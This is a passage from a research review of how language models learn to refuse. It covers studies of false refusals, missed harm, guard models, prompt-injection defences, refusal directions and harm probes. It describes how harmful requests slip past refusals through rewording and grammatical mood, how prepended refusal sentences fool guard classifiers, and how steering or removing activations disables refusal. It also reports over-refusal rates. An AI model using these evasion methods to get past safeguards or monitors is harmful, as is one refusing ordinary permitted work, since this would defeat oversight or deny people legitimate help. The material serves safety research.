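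If Li and Zhao are right that trained refusals depend on shallow cues, a model with such refusals should block harmless actions that sound dangerous and carry out dangerous ones that sound routine. They cite their own earlier experiments with models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. These models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, before they had read any outside material, compared with 3% for the model without this training. The model without this training also refused a planted request to delete a user's account that contained none of the usual warning words, while a trained model carried out attacks of this kind 78% of the time.

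These striking results come mostly from defences against prompt injection, which differ from ordinary refusal training. The paper is a position paper that rests on three studies by its own authors. Its claim that no training could solve the problem is too strong, because users and developers often tell an agent what it may do. An agent told that it may read files but not delete them, for example, has the relevant information. The argument applies best where nobody has stated the limits, or where an attacker can fake the statement.

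Li and Zhao also point out that counting refusals can't detect an agent that does what the user wanted but takes more access than it needs, for example by using a tool that can change a whole account when the task involves only one folder. They propose having a separate program compare each action with the permissions the user has granted. This check doesn't depend on how a request is worded, so an adversary gains nothing by rewording it. Someone still has to specify the permissions, which Li and Zhao list as an unsolved problem for open-ended tasks.

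### Does reasoning first help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This could help a model judge a request by its meaning rather than its wording. It might recognize that a question about killing a process concerns a computer program, or that an innocently worded question has a dangerous purpose. If so, reasoning should reduce both false refusals and missed harm.

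Prompting models to reason before answering has had mixed effects on false refusals. In an early test, *Think Before Refusal* raised Llama-2-7B-chat's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 86% to 94%, with no loss of safety, by prompting the model to reflect before answering. Kim and Kim found no consistent reduction in false refusals across four model families when they added a general instruction to think step by step.

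The most thorough comparison of refusals with and without reasoning is by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They ran four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. Each model answered every prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and a prompt counted as refused in each setting if most of the answers were refusals. Depending on the model and the kind of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same label in both settings. Reasoning did not reduce both errors, complying with harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, in any model. Three models complied more often with reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

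Other studies of missed harm disagree about whether reasoning makes models safer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts, and turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers in all three, from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B model. *SafeRBench* (2025) also compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning made the smallest and largest models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer. The effect seems to depend on the prompts and the scoring method as well as the model. It may be very small in the larger commercial systems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models, and reasoning changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points.

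One explanation is that the model's answer is mostly settled before it reasons. Ri and colleagues could use a model's internal state at the first token of reasoning to predict fairly well whether it would refuse. Once they held the first fifth of the reasoning fixed, the outcome rarely changed. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning chains switched at some point between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

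The reasoning does affect whether the model refuses, though. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that fixing a particular chain of reasoning made the outcome much more predictable, so the model had not fully decided before it began reasoning. For some prompts, two opening sentences of reasoning with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. In those cases the refusal depended on the wording of the model's own reasoning, which is still a shallow cue.

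None of these studies directly measured whether reasoning makes models less dependent on cues, because none varied a request's wording while keeping its harm constant and tested it with reasoning both on and off. Still, a model that had learned not to rely on wording should miss fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones, and the models Ri and colleagues tested did not do both. Most methods designed to make models reason about safety also failed to reduce both kinds of error. One cut missed harm in Qwen3-8B from 87% to 31% but raised false refusals from 6% to 45%. Another cut GPT-OSS-20B's false refusals from 45% to 15% but raised missed harm from 27% to 72%.

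## What safety training teaches: experiments on training data

Most of the tests so far examined finished models, whose training data outsiders rarely know. If a finished model refuses a harmless question about killing a computer process, a researcher can find out that the word "kill" matters, but not how the model came to rely on it. Researchers can find that out with retraining experiments, in which they train copies of one model on datasets that differ in a single respect and then give every copy the same test. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference in the copies' behavior must come from the data.

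*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a simple example. The researchers filtered a collection of restaurant reviews to keep only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive opinion whenever "ambiance" appeared.

The person who assembles refusal data can plant a cue like this by accident. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the curator's intent as a common cause of both the task in the examples and a flavour that all the examples share. Training can't separate the two. Someone who writes a few hundred clearly harmful requests will probably write blunt ones, so bluntness and harm occur together in the data. Grammatical form can become a cue in the same way if most of the harmful requests share the same form.

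### What remains when the harm is removed

Xue and colleagues tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and write a harmless request that kept them. One original asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The harmless version asked how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the new request, they tried again. They call the results *refusal triggers*. They also made three reworded versions of each, progressively less like the original.

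They then trained a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been removed. The table shows how often it refused these harmless requests. In the last column, the training data also included ordinary harmless requests with answers, and refusals had a weight of α = 0.2 in the loss.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on harmful requests only | Harmless requests mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
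| Same content, new words | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| One detail dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Loosely related | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The jump to 100% is less informative than it looks, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its training data perfectly by refusing everything, and this one also refused almost all of the loosely related requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) ran into the same problem in its experiments and notes that a model that refuses indiscriminately passes every safety measure for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The last column is better evidence, because the model refused more often there the closer a request was to the harmful ones it had trained on.

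Some refusals had little to do with triggers, even when harmless data was mixed in. In a related comparison, Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The resulting model refused 96% of school maths problems, which have no events in common with requests about burglary or fraud. It may have learned to answer whatever resembled Alpaca and refuse the rest.

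Their repair replaces Alpaca with only 248 harmless examples, built from the triggers themselves and paired with answers.

| Test set | Before training | With Alpaca | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
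| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2.1% |

False refusals fell sharply, but missed harm rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one set and from zero to 2.1% on the other. The paper says that the repair brought false refusals below their level before training, but in its figures they stayed above that level on all five harmless test sets for this model.

The harmless examples need to closely resemble the harmful ones to be useful. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the loosely related versions of the triggers, the model refused 60% of everyday requests instead of 21%, though it also answered fewer harmful ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy, led to a similar trade-off. With Alpaca, the model refused 98% of the hard lookalikes and no maths problems, and it answered 8% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests.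 Switching to the matched examples lowered refusals of the lookalikes to 57% but raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests answered to 25%.

All these figures come from counting key phrases, which sometimes misclassifies answers. These errors can't explain a fall from 96% to 1% on maths problems, but they could account for part of the smaller changes in missed harm.

### Why refusals spread to lookalikes

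Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation of how a refusal spreads from one request to another. Every training step adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to refuse some harmful request x. The same parameters also affect its response to other requests. For a simplified model that only chooses between refusing and answering, a small step changes the log-odds of refusing another request x′ by about:

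change = step size × K(x′, x) × (1 − current probability of refusing x)

K(x′, x) is the inner product of two gradients, one for each request. Each gradient lists how each parameter affects the model's response to that request. K is large when the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. If K is large for a harmful request and a harmless lookalike, teaching the model to refuse the first also teaches it to refuse the second, even though the lookalike never appears in the training data.

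Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes was high throughout safety tuning, so the tuning wasn't teaching the model to separate them. Refusals of harmful prompts and lookalikes rose together. By the end, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but also over 20% of the lookalikes. Early in its training, a smaller model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

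The formula also accounts for the results with refusal triggers. Training a model to answer a close lookalike partly reverses the parameter changes that the refusals caused, whereas training it to answer an unrelated Alpaca question mostly changes other parameters. But training on lookalikes also makes the model somewhat less likely to refuse the harmful originals, which would explain why the matched examples increased missed harm.

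One approach is to reduce K before teaching any refusals. Lu and colleagues first trained the model to give harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes different internal representations, then applied ordinary safety tuning. They report fewer false refusals with most of the safety preserved. However, the first stage used all 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which was also one of the five sets they used to measure false refusals, so the other four are a fairer test.

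### The wording of the refusal itself

A refusal in training data usually has two parts, a stock statement that the model can't help and a rationale for refusing. Kim and Kim varied only these responses and kept the requests the same. They used 256 safety examples and four pretrained models with no earlier safety tuning. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of safe prompts that sound harmful, XSTest and OKTest, and two sets of harmful prompts.

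| Safety responses in training | XSTest, safe: answered | OKTest, safe: answered | AdvBench, harmful: answered | MaliciousInstruct, harmful: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Rationale in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |

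Removing the statement nearly doubled the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered. The share of harmful prompts answered rose by at most 4 percentage points in any row. Among the Mistral-7B models, the one that answered the largest share of safe prompts also answered the largest share of harmful ones. It answered 6% and 8% of the harmful prompts in the two sets, while the model trained on both parts answered 1% and none. On four harder collections, which include disguised requests, the rationale-only models did about as well as those trained on both parts.

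Response length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a refusal statement, most of the benefit remained. Moving the refusal statement from the beginning of the response to the end also helped, raising the share of safe XSTest prompts the model answered from 39% to 60%.

Surprisingly, a sentence in the response can affect which features of the request the model relies on. Kim and Kim attribute this to repetition. When they put the same friendly thank-you in front of every rationale, the model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, almost as few as with a real refusal statement. Replacing the stock refusal statement with 15 differently worded ones raised the figure from 39% to 55%. A plausible explanation is that a fixed opening forces the model to choose between two kinds of response at the first word, and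 a single alarming word in the request may be enough to make that choice. To predict a rationale that names the requested act, however, the model has to work out what the user wants.

In their most direct test, Kim and Kim planted a cue in the training data. They picked five words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained five versions of the model on the same 256 requests. In each version's data, only the responses to requests containing one chosen word, roughly 51 of them, began with a refusal statement. The other responses were plain rationales. They then gave every version 50 harmless questions for each word.

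| Word in the harmless question | Answered, no statements in training | Answered, statements tied to another word (average) | Answered, statements tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 83% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 66% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 89% | 72% |

Each version did worst on its own word. Some of these differences are only three questions out of 50, and results on "money" questions were worse whichever word the statements went with, so part of the "money" effect wasn't specific. But all five differences are in the same direction, and they average 11 percentage points. The comparison is close to Tinbergen's ideal of two dummies that differ in one feature, because the requests and the reasons for refusing them were identical in all five versions. Moving about 51 stock sentences therefore changed which word the model treated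 as a warning.

### One request in several forms

A common defence against disguised harmful requests is to train the model to refuse examples of them. But if only harmful requests are disguised in the training data, the model may learn to refuse the disguise. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts both harmful and harmless requests into the same seven forms, such as role-play and translation. It starts with 250 harmful requests and 500 everyday ones from Alpaca. All the versions of one request make up an *intent group*. The desired response restates the request in plain form, then refuses or answers it.

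To find out which parts of the training data mattered, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on several versions of it. They measured how often the resulting models refused harmful requests in altered SORRY-Bench prompts, and how often they wrongly refused the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, which resemble harmful ones.

| Training data | Altered harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
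|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22% | 26% |
| Harmful requests only | 39% | 66% |
| Harmless requests added in plain form | 41% | 73% |
| Harmless requests added in the same seven forms | 44% | 76% |
| Plain harmless requests, restating first | 48% | 53% |
| Same seven forms, restating first | 64% | 70% |

The two ingredients together made the model much better at refusing altered harmful requests. But putting harmless requests into the same forms as harmful ones didn't reduce false refusals, probably because the harmless requests came from Alpaca, which contains few alarming words. Matching the forms stops form from predicting harm, but it leaves other shallow cues, such as alarming words, as predictive as before, and OR-Bench tests vocabulary and subject matter.

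Wu and colleagues also tried changing the loss. For each version x of a request, they computed a score from the model's probabilities just after the restatement:

s(x) = log-probability of the likeliest refusing word − log-probability of the likeliest answering word

They took three versions of the same request at a time and added two penalties to the usual loss. One is the variance of the three scores, which is zero when the model gives all three versions the same score. The other applies when the average score is below a margin m for a harmful request or above −m for a harmless one, and equals max(0, m − average) or max(0, m + average) respectively. Suppose that m is 5 and that three versions of a harmful request score 8, 6 and −2. The negative score means that the model leans towards answering the third version. The average is 4, so the second penalty is only 1, but the variance is about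 19, which pushes the model to score the third version more like the other two.

With this method, Qwen refused 47% of the altered harmful requests and 17% of the lookalikes, down from 26% of lookalikes before any training. Neither penalty achieved this alone. The result is fragile, however. None of the other settings that Wu and colleagues tried for the margin and the weights brought the rate of false refusals below 26%, and one raised it to 61%. Llama and Mistral refused more lookalikes than before, and Qwen refused more of XSTest's safe prompts, 16% instead of 11%.

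The evidence on missed harm is more consistent. Wu and colleagues attacked three models with 15 kinds of disguise not used in training. On average, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the original models and 12% of the time after training with the two penalties. A model that had only memorised the seven training forms would not have improved this much. Greater caution probably explains some of the improvement in Llama and Mistral, but hardly any in Qwen. Successful attacks on Qwen fell from 48% to 17%, while its refusals of OR-Bench's harmless lookalikes also fell.

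Models that handle images provide similar evidence. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests to locate something in a picture. One model's training data contained no refusals of ordinary questions about pictures, yet after training it refused more of the harmful ones in all three areas tested. Refusal training can therefore carry over to forms of request that the model wasn't trained to refuse.

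### Guard models that trust a refusal

Guard models, which label answers as harmful or harmless, can also learn a shallow cue. *When Refusal Looks Safe* audits WildGuardMix, a popular training set for guards. Of its 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, and all of those refusals are labeled harmless. A second dataset labels only 114 of 19,750 refusals as harmful. This imbalance arises because people typically get harmless answers from safety-tuned models, which refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety tuning, which don't. The datasets therefore contain hardly any answers that use refusal language but still give the harmful information.

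The researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. For the guard trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.72% of all harmful answers. Three control sentences without a refusal did so in only 0.71%. The guard had originally flagged only 67% of the harmful answers, so at least one refusal sentence reversed the verdict for more than half of those it had flagged.

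Two guards trained on a more varied dataset, Aegis2, were barely affected. Refusal sentences changed 5.6% and 4.9% of their verdicts, and the controls changed 5.3% and 3.6%. Aegis2 has 5,200 added harmless answers, which include explanations of the danger and offers of other help as well as direct refusals, so a stock refusal is no longer the main sign of a harmless answer. The comparison suggests that this variety may protect guards, but these guards differ from the others in more than their training data. Training one guard on WildGuardMix with and without such answers would isolate their effect.

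The researchers repaired the guard without changing its training data. They searched it for internal components responsible for the changed verdicts and switched them off permanently. In the WildGuardMix guard, they switched off 8.6% of the components they could have removed, and the share of changed verdicts fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The guard also caught 72% of harmful answers, up from 67%. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16% to 3%, and the guards that also label refusals still recognised nearly all genuine refusals.

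The repair also worked when the refusal came in the middle or at the end of an answer, although the researchers had searched for the components using only refusals at the beginning. But they tested the repair with the same three sentences they had used in the search, so it is unknown whether it works with other wording. This matters because an adversary who mimics a refusal can choose its wording.

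### Defences against hidden instructions

Developers also train models to ignore prompt injections. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. In the training data for these defences, attacks tend to come late in the prompt, use certain words and concern a narrow range of topics. Li and colleagues used only harmless prompts to check whether the models had become biased by position, wording or topic.

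The evidence is strongest for the position bias. The researchers gave the models two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while Mistral without the defence failed to answer between 2% and 3% of each. For Llama with StruQ, the figures were 6% and 90%. The researchers counted any response from which they couldn't extract an answer as a refusal, including blank and garbled output.

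The Llama result could also reflect intended behaviour. The second question was in the part of the prompt reserved for outside data, and the defence is meant to stop the model from obeying text there. The instructions did tell the model to answer both questions, but ignoring the second is still partly what the developers trained it to do. This explanation doesn't apply to the Mistral prompts, because both questions were in the user's own instructions.

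The evidence for a bias towards particular words is mixed. Li and colleagues asked models whether each of 113 harmless prompts, all containing three words common in attacks, was an attack. Llama wrongly labelled 7% as attacks without a defence, 12% with StruQ and 16% with SecAlign. Mistral's error rate rose from 3% to 15% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 50 percentage points, comes from a separate commercial filter, which flagged 9% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of those with the attack words. But the two sets contained different prompts, and when the researchers deleted the attack words, the filter still flagged 47.7%. The words therefore explain about 11 points of the difference in that filter, although they explained 30 points in another.

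The evidence for a topic bias is weak. Average accuracy on three sets of science, general knowledge and maths questions fell from 32% to 13% in Llama with StruQ, and from 23% to 10% in Mistral with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar topics, but they had no comparison with familiar ones, so the defences may simply have made the models worse at everything. Five of the six averages they report are also within 0.1 points of those from the test with two questions per prompt. If these are the same results, the fall in accuracy partly reflects position bias and isn't separate evidence.

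### From small models to frontier training

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained them on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the desired response. Frontier developers use far more data, rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and have known about false refusals for years. The sizes of the effects certainly don't carry over to their models. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ordinary refusals, failed to answer 61% of XSTest's safe prompts, whereas the six commercial models that Jordan tested refused fewer than 3% of them.

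It is harder to say whether the mechanism carries over to larger models. Their training data doesn't mark the harmful part of a request either. Kim and Kim found the same advantage for rationales in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and Xue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not remove the false refusals. However, larger guards were generally harder to fool with a refusal sentence than smaller ones from the same family, which could mean that more capable models rely less on such cues. Even before safety tuning, a frontier model may also distinguish harmful requests from lookalikes well enough that refusals are unlikely to spread from one to the other.

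These experiments also explain false refusals better than they explain missed harm. Kim and Kim used planted words to make a model refuse harmless questions, but they didn't test whether the model would answer a harmful request more readily if those words were missing. Outsiders could run such a test on an open model fairly cheaply. Only the developer of a frontier model has its training data and the means to repeat the training with one thing changed.

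## What happens inside the model before it refuses

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The answer may not show which happened. The difference matters to developers because a model that already detects the harm only has to learn to refuse, whereas one that doesn't must first learn to detect it.

Outsiders can study what happens inside an open model before it refuses, because they can record its internal state while it reads a request, change that state and see whether the response changes.

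### The refusal direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. At each layer, the model represents the token as several thousand numbers, called *activations*, which carry what it has computed so far. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to *directions*, which are fixed patterns in how these numbers shift together.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a pattern in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

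refusal direction = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless instructions

If a token had only two numbers, and the two groups averaged (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction would be the difference, (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the groups. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

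Later work found more than one direction linked to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusals and false refusals. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

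The 2024 experiment also couldn't separate harm from refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. The direction might represent either the harmfulness of an instruction or the model's refusal to follow it.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need requests that the model handles wrongly, either harmful ones that it answers or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, first recorded the activations for harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered, which formed two clusters. They then checked which cluster the wrongly handled requests fell into.

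At the last token of the user's request, the requests that the model handled wrongly tended to cluster by harm, so a harmful request that the model would go on to answer was grouped with the other harmful ones. Chat systems add a few fixed tokens after the request to mark where the reply begins. At the last of these tokens, the mishandled requests clustered by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

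Clusters show only what a model's activations contain, so Zhao and colleagues also tested how each signal affects the model's replies. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. This separates the two signals because the correct reply to a harmful request is now an agreeable one. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

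This test has replicated only partly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. An apparent effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared under a stricter control.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some disguised harmful requests lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. When they retrained models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal barely changed. A model can therefore register harm and still answer, at least after such retraining. These findings don't establish whether ordinary rewording has the same effect.

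### Requests that are not commands

*Mood Matters* tests whether the grammatical form of a harmful request affects refusal. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms that varied in mood, tense and voice. They gave every version to 16 models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and let each model respond ten times. A request counted as successful if at least one of the ten responses was harmful.

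All 16 models were more vulnerable to harmful requests that were not phrased as commands. Switching from commands to the phrasing each model resisted least raised the attack success rate by 15 percentage points in the most robust model, Tulu-3 70B, and by 71 points in the least robust, Apertus 8B. Larger size did not reliably protect models, since in three families the larger model had the bigger increase. A guard model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 120.

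Counting the best of ten attempts makes the gap larger than counting a single attempt would. In Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers studied more closely, the gap was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 points when the model gave only its most likely answer. The 60-point gap is the relevant one for a persistent adversary, while the 24-point gap better reflects how strongly grammar affects a typical refusal.

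The gap is also distinct from the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described, in which a model refuses mainly through its opening words. The researchers tested a version of Gemma-2 9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method to refuse later in an answer too, and the gap was still 19 points, down from 25.

To find out whether the models still registered the harm, the researchers used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations. Theirs compares a prompt with the average harmful and the average harmless prompt:

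score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

The probe classifies a prompt as harmful if its average score across the layers is positive. The researchers trained the probe on commands only and tested it on all eight forms. The harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones, which made the test fairly hard. The probe was right about 70% of the time on every form, while the models' refusals varied widely. They conclude that the models recognise harm whatever the grammar and that something else stops the models from refusing.

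But guessing would be right half the time, so the probe's 70% accuracy is weak, and the models' own refusals were more accurate. In the same study, Gemma-2 9B refused 90% of the harmful commands and 10% of the harmless lookalikes, so it sorted 90% of those prompts correctly. The equivalent figures are 87% for Apertus 8B and 82% for Qwen-2.5 7B. The models must use some information about harm that the probe doesn't pick up, and that information could well be harder for them to extract from some grammatical forms. Part of the harm signal survives a change of grammar, since the probe's accuracy stays steady at 70%, but the models may not recognise harm equally well in every form.

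### Tracing refusal back to grammar

The researchers then used *causal mediation analysis* to look for internal features through which grammar affects refusal in Gemma-2 2B. If such a feature exists, changing it directly should change the refusal, even when the request stays the same.

Finding such a feature is difficult because each activation mixes many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* helps to separate them. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

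activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing the activation accurately and penalises it for using many directions at once. Ideally, each direction then stands for one recognisable thing. Another language model labels each direction, called a *feature*, from the texts that activate it most.

The researchers began with harmful requests that the model had answered and calculated how much slightly strengthening each early feature would raise the refusal signal. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features in each layer that were also more active in commands, using a separate collection of ordinary sentences to measure this. They then picked by hand the features whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing, and focused on one whose label refers to imperative verbs and commands.

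Across the seven other forms, the model had answered 97 of 700 harmful prompts. With the imperative feature amplified, it refused all 97. Amplifying three randomly chosen features equally strongly produced refusals in 18% of cases. Amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless lookalikes it had answered, depending on the form. Turning the feature down on harmful commands had much less effect. The model gave harmful answers to 8% of them and harmless responses instead of refusals to 23%. Amplifying similar features in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B made them refuse 97% and 98% of the harmful prompts they had answered.

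The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers selected features that raised the refusal signal, then tried many amplification strengths and kept the one that raised it most. A strong enough push towards refusal will make almost any model refuse, as the yoga example shows. The random features were not selected this way. A fairer control would be features that raise the refusal signal just as much but have nothing to do with grammar.

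The paper's own counts contradict its claim that grammar is a necessary condition for refusal, since the model refused 603 of the 700 harmful prompts that weren't commands. Its other description, a "soft AND-gate" that needs both harm and a command, is closer, but a sum like the one Tinbergen proposed for sticklebacks would also explain the results. Suppose the model refuses when its scores for harm and command-like wording add up to more than 5. A harmful request scores 4, a harmless lookalike 2 and an everyday request 0, and a command adds 2. The model then refuses only the harmful command. If the researchers amplify the command signal to 4, the model refuses both the harmful request and the lookalike, but still not the everyday request.

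If the amplification were stronger still, a model would eventually refuse everyday requests under the sum account, but never under a strict AND-gate. The researchers tested everyday commands without amplification, and three models refused at most 1% of them, as both accounts predict.

### Commands in the training data

The training data may have made grammar a cue, just as it creates refusal triggers. The researchers checked the published training data for Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. Between 59% and 87% of the prompts ended in a command, depending on the dataset and the training stage. The safety examples in Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 had a more even mix of commands and questions, but the researchers suggest that the bias in the rest of the data was too strong for this to help.

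A retraining experiment tests the idea more directly. The researchers trained three versions of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of the Tulu-3 data. One version got no safety examples, one got safety examples phrased as commands, and one got them in all eight forms. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts produced a harmful answer.

| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
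|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| The weakest form | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Average of the other six forms | 67% | 41% | 10% |

The version trained on harmful commands stopped answering them altogether but barely improved on the weakest form. This is good evidence that a refusal learned in one grammatical form can fail to carry over to another. Training on a mix of forms cut the attack success rate on the weakest form from 85% to 8%, with little change in general ability.

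The overall worst case improved less, from 85% to 23%, because commands became the weakest form. The researchers think the model became more likely to obey commands because the safety examples now included fewer of them, while the ordinary examples were still mostly commands. That increase also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the mixed examples made the model more cautious about everything.

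The experiment shows that the training data can cause the gap, but not where in the model the gap arises. The mixed examples may have taught the model to act on harm it already detected, or to detect harm in forms it had previously missed.

### Probes that fail outside their training data

The claim that models register harm without acting on it depends heavily on probes, which can fail badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven open models, using one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections.

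Wang and colleagues then tested probes on other collections. Probes trained on one of two malicious sets, with Alpaca's everyday instructions as the harmless examples, detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe on Llama-3.1 70B detected fewer than 1% of them. The researchers also built classifiers that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model. These scored between 84% and 100% on the original collections, mostly above 95%, so the probes' near-perfect scores there required little understanding.

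Further tests showed that the probes relied heavily on how prompts were worded. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless prompts, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly labelled as malicious 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

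This is better evidence that the probes were badly trained than that the models don't represent harm at all, the possibility Wang and colleagues raise in response. Their probe on Qwen2.5-7B recognised under 2% of AdvBench's harmful prompts, yet Kwon found that a much smaller model from the same family refused every AdvBench prompt in his test. The smaller model must have had some information that separated those prompts from harmless ones, and the larger one presumably has it too.

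A probe learns whatever most easily separates its two training sets, and activations carry grammar, topic and style as well as harm. One of the malicious sets is called ForbiddenQuestions, whereas Alpaca, the harmless set, consists largely of instructions. A probe could have separated these two by learning to tell questions from instructions, and it would then have labelled AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless. Because a probe can fail through its own shortcut learning, its failure doesn't show that the model relies on shallow cues. Success shows that the model represents harm only if the probe also beats classifiers given only the text.

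### Does the model register more than it acts on?

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made that comparison for 15 open models. They tested 38 ways of reading the activations on 2,248 prompts with misleading wording. Some were harmful requests made to look harmless with a respectable justification, and others were everyday instructions made to look harmful with a violent word.

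First they checked whether the readings at the two positions really differ. A reading that seems to track harm might just track the model's own plan to refuse, because the two usually go together. So they took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at the prompts that one refused and the other answered. For model A they calculated the probability that its reading is higher on a prompt that A refused than on one that only B refused, and did the same for B:

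own-decision score = (probability for A) + (probability for B) − 1

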